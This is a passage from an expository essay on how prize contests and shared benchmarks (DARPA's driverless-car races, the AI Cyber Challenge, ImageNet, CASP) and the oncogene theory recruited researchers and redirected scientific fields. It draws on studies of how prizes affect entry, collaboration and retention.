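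DARPA's first two races were winner-takes-all, yet many of the leading teams returned. The failure of 2004 may have helped, because no team had lost to another, the prize was still unclaimed, and everyone had seen that the problem was unsolved. By 2007 DARPA had added second and third prizes and was paying some teams up to $1 million each in advance, which made the contest partly a grant programme.

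The fixed date mattered too. Researchers can work on a complicated machine for years without assembling the whole thing, but a race forces a team to assemble it by a set date. The date also lets a professor plan a student project around the event. The Clay Institute's million-dollar mathematics prizes have no deadline, which is sensible for problems that might take a century but gives nobody a reason to start this year.

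All the vehicles faced the same desert course in front of journalists, investors and rival teams, so everyone could see which ones worked. Laboratory demonstrations are harder for outsiders to compare, because each laboratory can choose its own conditions. The public failure in 2004 made the field look hopeless to some observers, but it also made the 2005 success convincing.

DARPA then changed the task before the teams could settle into refining desert racers. The Urban Challenge of 2007 required vehicles to merge, pass, park and negotiate intersections, and judges scored them on time and on how well they obeyed California's traffic rules. DARPA says this was the first time autonomous vehicles had interacted with both manned and unmanned traffic in a city setting. People who had learned to detect rocks now had to predict what other drivers would do. Success in the desert led to a harder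 problem within two years, unlike Dehn's solution to Hilbert's third problem.

### What happened to the professors who took part

Sigurdson's 2021 doctoral dissertation is the best attempt to measure whether the 2005 race created a community. It covers more than 1,600 scientists and compares the publications of professors who took part with those of professors who did not, before and after the event. Over the next ten years, participants had 31% more distinct co-authors a year than the comparison would predict, or about four extra people. They also worked more often with researchers from other disciplines. The effects were strongest at prestigious universities.

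Part of the increase came from participants writing about two more papers a year than the comparison group, which wrote about five. More surprisingly, most of the extra co-authors were not from other teams. This makes it less likely that the race worked chiefly by introducing roboticists to one another, and more likely that participants learned during it how to work with people from other disciplines and kept doing so with colleagues elsewhere. The race may still have helped companies recruit by bringing people together, which a count of co-authors would not show.

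Sigurdson also examined whether the race changed which ideas roboticists used. After the 2005 race, participants described their work in a special issue of a journal. Sigurdson took the papers cited there from before the contest was announced and compared them with other robotics papers of the same period. The cited papers gained 18% more citations afterwards than the others. Among journal articles alone the figure was 36%, but the margins of error are very wide. Sigurdson interprets this to mean that a public test helps a discipline recognise which of several competing approaches works. If so, the result of the race, rather than persuasion, slightly redirected the field.

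These comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of the race from the character of the people who entered it. A professor willing to spend a year on a robot truck with mechanics and students may have been about to become more collaborative anyway. To reduce this problem, Sigurdson matched participants with non-participants who had looked equally likely to enter, and separately excluded the top-performing teams, whose members were unusually collaborative. The main result held in both checks. But matching works only on traits that appear in the data, such as past publications, and an interest in large joint projects may not show up there until someone has joined one.

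### From the desert to the taxi

Thrun started Google's self-driving project in 2009 and recruited from both leading universities. Chris Urmson, who was technical director of Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007, joined him and later led the project, which became the company Waymo in 2016. Urmson then co-founded Aurora, which develops driverless trucks. Bryan Salesky, another member of the 2007 team, co-founded Argo AI, which closed in 2022 after its backers Ford and Volkswagen withdrew. Kyle Vogt, who worked on an entry for the 2004 race as a student, co-founded Cruise, whose robotaxis General Motors stopped funding in 2024.

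Equipment moved as well as people. David Hall, who owned a loudspeaker company, entered the early races with his brother. He was dissatisfied with the sensors he could buy, so he built a spinning unit with 64 lasers that scanned all around a vehicle. He sold it to other teams, and five of the six finishers in 2007 carried one. Companies' early self-driving cars used the same device.

These examples are good evidence of carry-over from the races to commercial self-driving, but weaker evidence of retention, because they are the careers that became famous. The 2005 race drew 195 teams, so most entrants must have gone back to other work, and a list of founders leaves them out. Sigurdson's study follows professors, who were only some of the participants and already had research careers. The leading teams clearly kept many of their members in the field, but this evidence doesn't show what share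 of all the newcomers stayed.

Driverless cars are now an ordinary commercial service in some cities. Research & Development World describes them on the streets of Austin, San Francisco and Shanghai, and names Waymo and Tesla among the companies betting on robotaxi fleets. The armed forces missed Congress's target by a wide margin. When DARPA listed the military results in 2014, a year before the deadline, it named development projects such as a version of *TerraMax* for the Marine Corps and vehicles by TORC Robotics, which grew out of one of the 2007 finishers. Five years later, Daimler's truck division bought a majority of TORC, which turned to commercial freight. A decade after the deadline, the US Army was still testing prototypes of robotic combat vehicles. Ukraine has used many ground robots against Russia, but soldiers steer most of them remotely, which is closer to the wording of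 the 2001 law than to DARPA's race.

The researchers went to technology companies because many more people want a taxi than a driverless supply truck, and these companies could pay far more than a defence contractor. The technical needs of the two uses also diverged. A combat vehicle may come under fire, and may lack the detailed maps, painted lanes and good satellite signal that a robotaxi can rely on. DARPA contributed to this divergence when it moved the third race from open desert to streets with California's traffic rules, although soldiers need to drive in cities too.

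Judged by the sponsor's purpose, the contest achieved two steps and part of a third. Outsiders entered in large numbers, and a core of them stayed. Their methods reached military prototypes, but went mostly into civilian cars. Redirection certainly happened, though not the kind Congress had asked for. Self-driving became an industry with its own jobs, investors and regulations, and it lasted after DARPA's prizes ended. Absorption did not happen, since almost nobody kept racing robots through deserts for its own sake. The contest attracted the right people and taught them the right skills, but a richer civilian industry then employed them.

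Something similar had happened with the earlier Kremer Prizes for human-powered flight. In 1979 Paul MacCready's team won one of them, worth £100,000, for pedalling an aircraft across the English Channel. The National Academies report that the core of another human-powered flight team, Daedalus, later formed a company to build robotic aircraft for upper-atmosphere research. The team's members had learned how to make very light aircraft, but there was no market for pedalled ones.

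This does not prove that the races caused the industry. *A Guide to Challenge Prizes 2026* (2026), which promotes such contests, credits innovators in DARPA's contest with developing driverless cars. That is true of many individuals, but Carnegie Mellon's self-steering minivan was already on the road in 1995, and German engineers were running self-driving cars on motorways in the same years. Lasers and computers were also getting cheaper regardless of DARPA. DARPA's *Grand Challenge* claims more modestly that the races helped to create "a mindset and research community". The industry would most likely have arrived without the races, but later and with different people in charge.

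### Robots for disasters and software that repairs itself

DARPA held prize contests again on problems where the sponsor's goal related differently to commercial demand. After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in 2011, it launched the Robotics Challenge to develop robots that could work in places too dangerous for people. To let programmers compete without building a robot, it held a contest in simulation and lent humanoid robots to some of the teams that did well.

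The final took place in June 2015. Each robot had an hour to attempt eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. In the final scores, only three of the 23 teams earned all eight points: KAIST of South Korea, the Florida institute IHMC, and Carnegie Mellon. KAIST won $2 million. Defense Media Network reports that eight teams finished every task, but it may have confused the number of teams with the number of tasks.

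Here too, a company recruited the researchers early. Google bought Schaft, a Japanese firm whose robot went on to win the trials in December 2013, and then withdrew it from the final. Gill Pratt, the official who had run the challenge, left to head Toyota's new research institute and hired other roboticists there. Disaster response gained much less. Emergency services buy few robots, and rarely, so no customer kept the winners working on the original problem. A prize can get a team to build a machine that works for an hour on a known course, but someone else has to pay for the years of work that make it dependable.

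In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built software to find and repair security flaws in other software without human help. The prize money was nearly $30 million, according to *Eyes on the Prize* from UIDP, an organisation that links universities and companies. In the final, the seven teams' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source programs, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. A team led from Georgia Tech won $4 million.

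This contest's results were more likely to carry over into practical use. It tested entrants' systems on the same programs that the sponsor wanted to protect, and its rules required finalists to release those systems as open-source software. Anyone who maintains such a program can therefore use them, even if every member of the winning team takes a job elsewhere. The contest was less ambitious as a way to recruit people, because many entrants already specialized in computer security. One finalist, Shellphish, had also reached the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. It is too soon to tell how many of the newcomers will stay in the field.

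### Evidence from inducement prizes

Stories about successful contests are a poor guide to contests in general. The IBM Center for The Business of Government, for instance, drew its advice on designing prizes from three cases, including DARPA's races, that it chose because they were widely regarded as successes. Challenge Works has designed and run over 100 prizes and has reason to favor them, yet its review concedes that robust evidence of their effect is scarce.

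In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, the most thorough study of prize contests, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas examined the farm machinery contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held each year from 1839 to 1939. They matched some 15,000 competing inventions to British patent records. Doubling the number of awards was associated with a 33% increase in entrants. Medals had more effect than money, apparently because a manufacturer could advertise a medal to buyers.

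A sponsor may offer prizes in areas that are already growing, which makes the prizes appear to cause growth that would have happened anyway. Between 1856 and 1872, the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed schedule, so it could not choose the most fashionable group each year. This comes fairly close to an experiment. In those years, each extra medal was associated with about 8% more patents, and doubling the prize money with only 1% more. Over the whole century, most of the estimates for patents were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The study is good evidence that prizes attract entrants and moderate evidence that they lead to more invention. It has little bearing on retention because it does not follow the inventors afterwards. Nor does it show that prizes draw people into a new field, since a plough maker who enters a plough contest already works in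 that field.

### Evidence from recognition prizes

There is much more data on recognition prizes, because there are hundreds of them and they honour research that databases can track. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, collected 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had not won a prize but had shown the same year-by-year pattern over the previous ten years in papers, citations, the standing of their leading scientists, and the numbers of newcomers, continuing authors and star scientists.

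The two groups separated in the year after the prize. Ten years on, prizewinning topics had these advantages over their matches:

| Measure | Difference after ten years |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% more |
| Citations | 33% more |
| Authors new to the topic | 37% more |
| Highly cited scientists from across the discipline | 47% more |
| Authors who continued to publish on the topic | 55% more |

Almost half of the newcomers were publishing for the first time, so they had no earlier specialty to leave. The last row is the most useful for judging retention, though it gives the number of people who stayed, not the share. More newcomers will lead to more continuing authors later, even if each newcomer is as likely to leave as before. But that effect alone should raise the number of continuing authors by at most 37%, the increase in newcomers. The number rose by 55%, so people probably also became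 more likely to stay.

Money does not appear to explain the growth. Among topics whose grants from the US National Institutes of Health Jin and colleagues could trace, prizewinning topics had no more funding than their matches before the prize, and their funding stayed flat afterwards. Topics grew most after prizes for recent work, and they grew more after prizes within one discipline than after general ones. Growth was slightly higher after prizes that carried money than after those that did not. A prize may work mainly by signalling to young scientists that a topic offers good careers.

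Jin and colleagues rightly describe the link as statistical, not causal. The experts on a prize committee know things that do not yet show up in publication counts. Suppose two topics have grown at the same rate for ten years, but specialists have just learned that a new instrument will transform one of them. The committee honours that topic, which then grows rapidly. The data would look the same whether the prize caused the growth or the committee foresaw it. Only 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew their own matches, so a prize is far from a guarantee of growth. The clearest test would be to choose winners at random from a committee's shortlist, but few committees would accept this.

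A prize that draws newcomers from neighbouring topics moves people around without enlarging the discipline. Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart found that when biomedical scientists won a prestigious appointment, other people's papers on closely related subjects tended to receive fewer citations, except where the subject had been neglected. Recruiters for a small field might not mind taking people from a large one, and a neglected field may have the most to gain from a prize. But a prize for past work needs an achievement to honour. The topics in Jin and colleagues' study already had an author with ten papers on them, whereas DARPA could announce its race before anyone had driven a robot across a desert.

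Prize winners may leave the field that the prize draws others into. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran compared mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal with similarly brilliant contenders who had not. The two groups published at similar rates until the award. Afterwards the medallists wrote fewer papers and spent more time studying unfamiliar topics, now that they could risk changing field.

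## Scoring everyone on one dataset, as ImageNet did

A contest on a shared dataset costs far less to enter than DARPA's races did. The organisers choose a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, and publish a *training set* of examples with the right answers. Each team writes a program that learns from these examples. The organisers then score every program on a second collection, the *test set*, whose answers they have withheld. A program that has only memorised the training examples will do badly on the test set, so a good score is evidence that it has learned something it can apply to new cases. The data, the task and the score make up a *benchmark*, which researchers can go on using after the contest ends.

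The most famous benchmark, ImageNet, is a collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and within two years almost every entrant was using neural networks. The organisers had not set out to promote neural networks.

### An answer to John Pierce

The shared-task method grew out of a dispute about speech recognition research. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor, published a letter attacking the field's standards. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's (2010) obituary of one of the field's pioneers, quotes from the letter. Pierce compared speech recognition's appeal to funders with that of schemes "for turning water into gasoline". He thought the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned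 anything certain from it. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. Many American researchers then left the field or kept to very limited problems, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary.

Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, turned the work into an experiment by having his group compare different programs on the same training and test material, with scores computed automatically. Charles Wayne adopted the idea when he started a speech programme at DARPA in 1986. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, give an earlier role to another DARPA manager, Allen Sears, who in 1985 had a small budget and wanted to measure what it bought. He proposed awarding the grant to the team with the most accurate program and requiring all the teams to share their methods.

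Wayne asked a government standards body, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to prepare the data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that one early dataset, TIMIT, holds about five hours of speech, with 630 people speaking ten sentences each. The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. Carnegie Mellon's program followed rules that people had written. The company BBN entered a *hidden Markov model*, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states and estimates from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. BBN won narrowly. The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical model won easily. A BBN scientist told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

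Funders gained protection against the "glamour and deceit" Pierce had complained of. They also gained a record of gradual progress, which Liberman says justified decades of steady funding before speech recognition had a successful product. Many researchers disliked the constant testing and said they felt as if they were back in kindergarten. But newcomers now had a well-defined task and the materials to attempt it.

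The old system had been much harder on outsiders than scoring on a shared dataset, where a result does not depend on who a researcher's supervisor was. From the 1960s, DARPA gave large grants with few conditions to a handful of leading AI researchers, who also helped to plan its programme. Edward Feigenbaum, who belonged to this circle, said in an interview quoted by Koch and Peterson that the students of a few named professors were "in" and that this was "very political".

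### Fourteen million photographs

By the 2000s shared tasks had spread to computer vision, but the datasets were small. PASCAL VOC, the leading contest in object recognition, had 20 categories and about 20,000 images in 2010. ImageNet's creators wanted photographs for most of the nouns in English. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and searched the web for each one in several languages. By August 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to the organisers' own history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

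A few students could not have checked so many pictures, so the organisers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each photograph showed the right object. They asked for more votes in difficult categories, such as Burmese cats, than in easy ones. When they checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand, they found five mistakes. Many of the workers earned less than the minimum wage, which some of the researchers have said they regret.

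The yearly contest began in 2010 with 1,000 of the categories. Teams received about 1.2 million labelled training images. From 2011 the test set had 100,000 images, whose labels the organisers kept secret. Each program could name five categories per image, and its *top-5 error* was the share of images for which none of the five was correct. The organisers allowed five guesses because many photographs contain several objects but have only one label. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

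| Year | Teams | Winning top-5 error | How the winning program worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | Hand-designed image features |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | Hand-designed image features |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | Neural network |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% | Neural networks |
| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% | Neural network |

Among teams that used only the training data supplied, the winning error fell to 3.57% in 2015, about 3% in 2016 and 2.25% in 2017, the last year of the classification contest. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts the error of a trained person at about 5%.

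The dataset alone did not attract many teams. Only four took part in the competition's second year and six in its third. The number jumped in 2013, after the neural network's victory. Six teams entered only a new task, finding every object in a picture, but another 18 classified images, three times as many as the year before. The data had been free and the competition easy to enter from the start, but in 2013 researchers also had a new method that they could copy and expect to improve.

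### How large the 2012 result was

Before 2012 the leading programs worked in stages. Engineers chose which features of an image to measure, such as the directions of edges in small patches. One stage summarised these measurements as a long list of numbers, and another learned to separate the categories using the lists. The winners in 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, left out the hand-designed stages. Their network, now known as AlexNet, took in the colour values of the pixels and passed them through eight layers of simple calculations. During training, the computer repeatedly adjusted the network's 60 million parameters to reduce its errors, so the network learned for itself which features were useful.

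Koch and Peterson describe AlexNet as nearly identical in design to a network that Yann LeCun built in 1989, which had about 10,000 parameters. The Toronto team could train a far larger network because they had over a million labelled images and ran the calculations on graphics cards made for video games.

Their best entry had an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. Someone who doubted the result could first ask whether the winners had been lucky in the choice of test images. If a program gets a share p of n randomly chosen images wrong, the standard error of that share is

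√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100,000 images, the standard error is 0.11 percentage points for the winner and 0.14 for the runner-up. The standard error of the gap between them is √(0.11² + 0.14²), or about 0.18 points. The gap was 10.9 points, which is 60 times its standard error, while particle physicists ask for five times before they announce a discovery.

The Toronto team had trained their 15.3% entry on extra photographs. With only the contest's data, their error was 16.4%. That reduces the gap to 9.8 points, which is still more than 50 times its standard error. With a test set of 200 images, the same gap would have been only about 2.4 times its standard error, and a critic could have asked for the result to be repeated.

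The gap was also large by the standards of the field. The next three teams in 2012 were within a point of one another, and the best of them did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. Some categories had changed, so the two years are not strictly comparable, but the older approach had evidently stopped improving quickly.

Most specialists had given up on neural networks before this result. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as saying that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" the kind of network that won. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls a stigma around the subject and says that it took "striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood" to change people's minds. Computer vision researchers already accepted the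 test, and many had prepared entries for it. The organisers had no stake in neural networks, and nobody outside their group had seen the answers. This made the result much harder to dismiss than a demonstration in the Toronto laboratory on pictures the team had chosen.

ImageNet probably made the change happen sooner and gave everyone the same reason to change at the same time. Wilson thinks that without such benchmarks the change might have taken many more years, or might still not have happened, but that is probably too strong. Koch and Peterson point out that neural networks were also doing well on other image datasets and on language tasks, and that histories of AI tend to dramatise the ImageNet contest. Graphics cards were also getting faster regardless of ImageNet.

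### Two years to change a discipline's methods

Nobody entered a deep neural network in 2010 or 2011, and only the Toronto team did in 2012. The vast majority of entries used one in 2013, and almost all did in 2014. The names on the teams show that many of the same people had switched. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman of Oxford were on a team that came third in 2012 using hand-designed features, with an error of 27.0%. In 2014 they came second using a network of up to 19 layers, with an error of 7.3%. Fengjun Lv, who had been on the winning team in 2010, entered alone in 2014 and cited AlexNet as a source for his program. His error was 17.4%, well below his old team's in 2010.

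These researchers made a big change in method but kept the same subject, images, conferences and colleagues. Anyone who tried a neural network learned from the score within weeks whether it was better, whereas a scientist who moves from physics to biology has to wait years for comparable evidence. People with few credentials were also free to enter, and some did. One team in 2013 consisted of a self-employed person and a high-school student from Fullerton, California. Their error of 82% was far too high to win. Andrew Howard, a consultant, competed alone that year and had an error of 13.6%, about half that of the best older method.

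It is harder to establish how many entrants stayed. Nine of the 24 team names from 2013 reappear in 2014, but that count misses people who changed teams. Yangqing Jia competed for Berkeley and Pierre Sermanet for New York University in 2013, and both were on Google's winning team a year later. No one appears to have tracked all the entrants' later careers, as Sigurdson did for professors in the robot race.

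There is much better evidence that the work carried over to other problems. In 2014 Google's team also won one of the contests for finding every object in a picture, and most teams in that contest used the classification images as extra training data. Deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, then spread well beyond vision. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that since 2015 its use has grown faster than total research output in the health, life, physical and social sciences. The use of statistical methods designed to explain relationships, such as linear regression, has stagnated or grown more slowly than research as a whole.

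Institutions changed as well. In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded a conference for deep learning, the International Conference on Learning Representations, and *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats that year as the first of the new era. Two leading vision conferences gave their best-paper awards that year to work on large-scale recognition. Facebook hired LeCun to start a research lab, and Google hired Hinton. Neither Hilbert's list nor the phage course redirected research on this scale so quickly, and the change has lasted long after the contest ended.

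ImageNet's organisers wanted better object recognition and got it, but they had no plan to convert anyone to neural networks. If a team had reached a 16% error rate by improving hand-designed features, the same contest would have spread that method. LeCun and Hinton had spent decades trying to persuade colleagues to use neural networks, but results on someone else's dataset were more persuasive than their arguments. Like anyone who publishes a benchmark, an AI safety researcher who offers a robustness score to machine learning specialists can choose the problem but not what the specialists will learn from solving it.

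### The charge of monoculture

Koch and Peterson think the drawback of this success was a *monoculture*, in which nearly everyone pursues one approach and judges it by one value, accuracy. They interviewed 45 people, including DARPA managers, academics and company researchers, and analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues. They searched the papers for terms connected with five approaches to machine learning to estimate how the publication rate for each had changed. Work on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013. Work on rival methods, such as support vector machines and Bayesian models, stayed roughly level, so its share of the rapidly growing field fell.

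In their explanation, if researchers can publish in the best places only by beating the highest score, their safest plan is to take the current best program and improve it slightly. Someone with a different idea has to match years of other people's improvements before anyone will notice it. Neural networks also improve with more data and computing power. That favoured large companies, which had plenty of both and could raise their scores without a new idea.

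Benchmarks can also narrow the field by changing how researchers report results. Machine learning papers once commonly included a *learning curve*, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, and a method that learned from few examples looked good on it. Most authors have replaced these graphs with tables of final scores. A program that needs a million examples to reach 90% now ranks above one that reaches 89% with a thousand, and the table doesn't show how many examples each one used.

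In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Emily Denton and two colleagues found that researchers working on a given task increasingly used the same few datasets. Companies and elite universities had produced most of the benchmarks in use. Whoever makes a popular dataset therefore strongly influences what thousands of others work on. DARPA once had that power in speech recognition, and was open about wanting military applications.

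Koch and Peterson's data support the claim that research narrowed more clearly than the claim that benchmarks caused it. By their own account, researchers competed on benchmarks for about 25 years before 2012, and in that time decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each popular at some point. The narrowing began when one method performed far better than the rest. Some of it may reflect a sensible preference for what works. LeCun made a similar argument in 2017, after Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht compared deep learning to "alchemy" in a speech. He replied that researchers who keep to methods they have a theory for, and ignore ones that work better, are like someone who looks for lost keys under the street light.

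In 1988 and again in 2012, a benchmark allowed a minority to overturn what most specialists believed, which also counts against the charge that benchmarks are conservative. Both minorities, however, already had a better program. Neural networks would have lost on most benchmarks ten years earlier, when they were slow and difficult to train, and a researcher who needed a winning score to keep a job would have dropped them. A benchmark therefore helps outsiders whose idea already works, but it can push others to abandon an idea that needs ten more years of development. That is a serious drawback for a recruiter whose field consists mainly of questions nobody yet knows how to answer.

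### Whether the rankings hold on other data

Critics' more basic objection is that high scores may mean little. Researchers had tested programs on the same ImageNet pictures for almost ten years and had adjusted them to do better on those pictures. The programs could have been learning the peculiarities of one test.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this by making a new test. They collected photographs from the same website and period, paid people to label them using the original instructions, and selected 10,000. They then ran dozens of published programs on the new images, this time allowing each program only one guess per image.

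| Program | Accuracy on the original images | Accuracy on the new images |
|---|---|---|
| Best older method (Fisher vectors) | 35.1% | 24.1% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152, a version of the 2015 winner | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| Highest-scoring program in the study | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Every program did worse, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. Recht and colleagues equate the loss to about five years of progress. But the order of the programs hardly changed. The results lie close to a straight line:

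new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A program that scored 70% on the old images should score 57.5% on the new ones, and one that scored 80% should score 68.6%, so a ten-point gain on the old test became a gain of about eleven points on the new one. The gain would have been smaller on the new images if researchers had merely been fitting their programs to the old ones. Scores more likely fell because the new images were slightly harder. When the study used only the easiest candidate images, scores returned almost exactly to their original levels.

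AlexNet's 2012 win holds up on photographs that nobody had seen at the time. It beat the older method by 21 points on the original images and by 20 on the new ones. Those figures exaggerate its lead, because Recht and colleagues had to write their own version of the older program and it did much worse than the published one, but AlexNet was still clearly better. The claim that programs had overtaken people is weaker, since a small change in how someone selects the photographs can lower a program's score by more than the whole gap between programs and people.

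Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarises the standard complaints that benchmarks narrow research, that people game them, and that good scores often fail to carry over to the real world. He defends benchmarks by arguing that researchers should trust the rankings but not the scores. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page of the same title describes a severe test of this idea. Researchers used noisy web data to build ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. They trained the main programs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the programs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

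ImageNet's rankings could guide even people who had no interest in recognizing dog breeds or container ships. A doctor who wants a program to read scans can't expect the ImageNet winner to be 97% accurate in a hospital, but has good reason to expect its design to outperform the designs it beat on ImageNet.

*Position* (2026) continues the opponents' argument, calling the present system "epistemically fragile" and maintaining that machine learning should value ideas above small gains in score. It cites studies in which the best program depended on the choice of test set, or random variation between training runs was larger than the reported improvement. It also argues that the usual evaluations leave out energy use and fairness, and often fail to establish what a program has learned.

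These findings and Hardt's can both be right, because they concern performance gaps of different sizes. In the study by Recht and colleagues, the program that ranked first on the old images came third on the new ones, and the one that ranked fourth came first. Their scores on the old images had differed by only 0.4 points. AlexNet's lead was over twenty times as large. A benchmark is good at detecting a big advance but much less reliable for ranking the small ones that most papers report.

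Judging ideas instead of scores would help people whose work is original but not yet competitive. It would also return power to the people who decide which ideas are interesting, and before the 1980s such judgements favoured the students of a few professors. Kyunghyun Cho, another researcher interviewed in 2023, blames the profession's habits more than scoring itself. He thinks evaluation would improve a good deal if researchers did not "lazily maximize the number of publications".

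### A score that let a company into biology

ImageNet mostly changed the methods of people who already worked on images or machine learning, but a contest in structural biology brought in people from another science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, biologists have held a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), to see how well anyone can predict a protein's shape by computer.

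CASP has the same parts as ImageNet's contest. Entrants can learn from a public archive of known structures. The organisers give them the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have recently found but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. The main score is the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts within a set distance of their true positions, averaged over four distances from one to eight ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre).

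DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, entered in 2018 and came first. In 2020 its program AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 out of 100, and the organisers considered the problem largely solved for single proteins. Koch and Peterson quote the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who thought the problem suited DeepMind because it already came "with clear objectives and metrics", and who added that science is almost never like this. The company had to learn a good deal of biology, but it did not need biologists to believe in its approach beforehand, and its victory was as hard to dispute as AlexNet's.

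In this case the company, at least, both entered the field and stayed in it. It went on to release predicted shapes for some 200 million proteins and to work on drug design. Biologists now routinely use the predictions to study questions that weren't part of the contest. AlphaFold helped much less with an older question, how a chain folds step by step, which many scientists had hoped to understand, because it gives only the final shape. Koch and Peterson say that biology is no closer to an explanation than before, and that researchers now have to decide whether to keep looking for one. The CASP score measured only the shape, so a team could win without any interest in how the chain folds.

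Social scientists tried the same approach with less success. In 2017 Matthew Salganik and colleagues invited researchers to predict how the lives of children in a long-running American survey would turn out. Teams entered, and the organisers had a hidden test set and a clear score, but the data were too sparse for the machine learning programs of the time to predict well. Koch and Peterson think newer models might do better, though no model can recover information the survey didn't collect.

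## Supplying standard tools with a theory, as oncogene researchers did

In the early 1980s, cancer researchers from several specialties kept many of their own problems but adopted the same new methods, along with a theory about where to apply them. This was roughly the reverse of a benchmark contest, in which entrants bring new methods to a problem that someone else has chosen. According to the theory, cancer arises when something alters certain normal genes. Biologists call the altered versions *oncogenes*.

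The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied the change as it happened. Until 1986 she interviewed scientists, students and officials, observed university and company laboratories, and sat in on tumour biology courses. She wanted to know why people who already had laboratories, staff and unfinished work would switch to someone else's approach.

### From a chicken virus to human tumours

Michael Bishop, one of the field's founders, estimates in *What Causes Cancer* (2003) that cells divide 10,000 trillion times in a human lifetime. Even very rare damage to the genes that control cell division therefore happens often.

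Researchers found some of these genes by studying a virus that causes tumours in chickens, which Peyton Rous had described in 1911. *Stem Cell Theory of Cancer* (2021) recounts how Peter Duesberg and Peter Vogt traced the virus's ability to cause tumours to a single gene, *src*, by making mutant viruses that no longer caused them. In 1976 Bishop and Harold Varmus showed that genes like *src* come from harmless genes in normal animal cells, called *proto-oncogenes*.

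Robert Weinberg and other molecular biologists took DNA from tumours that no virus had caused, transferred it into other cells, and looked for the genes that made those cells cancerous. They found genes of the same class. In 1982 several laboratories traced the difference between a normal human gene and its counterpart from a bladder tumour to a single letter of DNA. *Cancer research and the mainstream of biology* (2025) lists other ways to activate an oncogene, such as moving the gene next to a stretch of DNA that keeps it highly active, or making extra copies of it.

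Oncogene researchers could therefore claim that viruses, chemicals, radiation and inherited defects all cause cancer by acting on one set of genes. Weinberg wrote in 1983 that cancer had seemed incomprehensible five years before but was beginning to make sense in light of the evidence.

### What makes a problem do-able

Scientists who like a theory still need something to do about it on Monday morning. Fujimura, Star and Gerson (1987), in *Méthodes de recherche en sociologie des sciences*, quote Fujimura's definition of a *do-able* problem, one for which work at three levels fits together:

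- *The experiment*: a set of tasks that someone can carry out.
- *The laboratory*: all its experiments and other tasks, which compete for the same people, equipment and money.
- *The social world*: the colleagues, sponsors and other laboratories concerned with the same family of problems.

An easy experiment still fails this test if nobody in the laboratory has time for it or no funder will pay for it. A tumour virologist told Fujimura that funders would reject anyone who warned them to expect no progress for five years. When the levels no longer fit together, researchers have to change the experiment, the laboratory or the audience.

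*The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988) describes how one laboratory took up oncogenes. Its head had been studying how radiation turns cells in a dish cancerous, and the new theory suggested two explanations. Radiation might mutate a proto-oncogene or move it to another place in the DNA, or it might damage the cell in a way that helps a viral oncogene insert itself. The laboratory could already irradiate cells and recognise the cancerous ones, but nobody there could examine their genes, so the head sent a graduate student to a nearby laboratory to learn how.

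The two hypotheses gave the student specific experiments to do, and the laboratory had to pay for only one person's training. Funders and journals were also eager for work on oncogenes. The student acquired a skill that employers wanted, and the laboratory head gained a new line of research without giving up radiation research. Myers found that NIH money mostly attracted scientists whose work was already close to the topic being funded. Oncogene researchers brought their topic close to work many laboratories were already doing.

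### Tools that anyone could order

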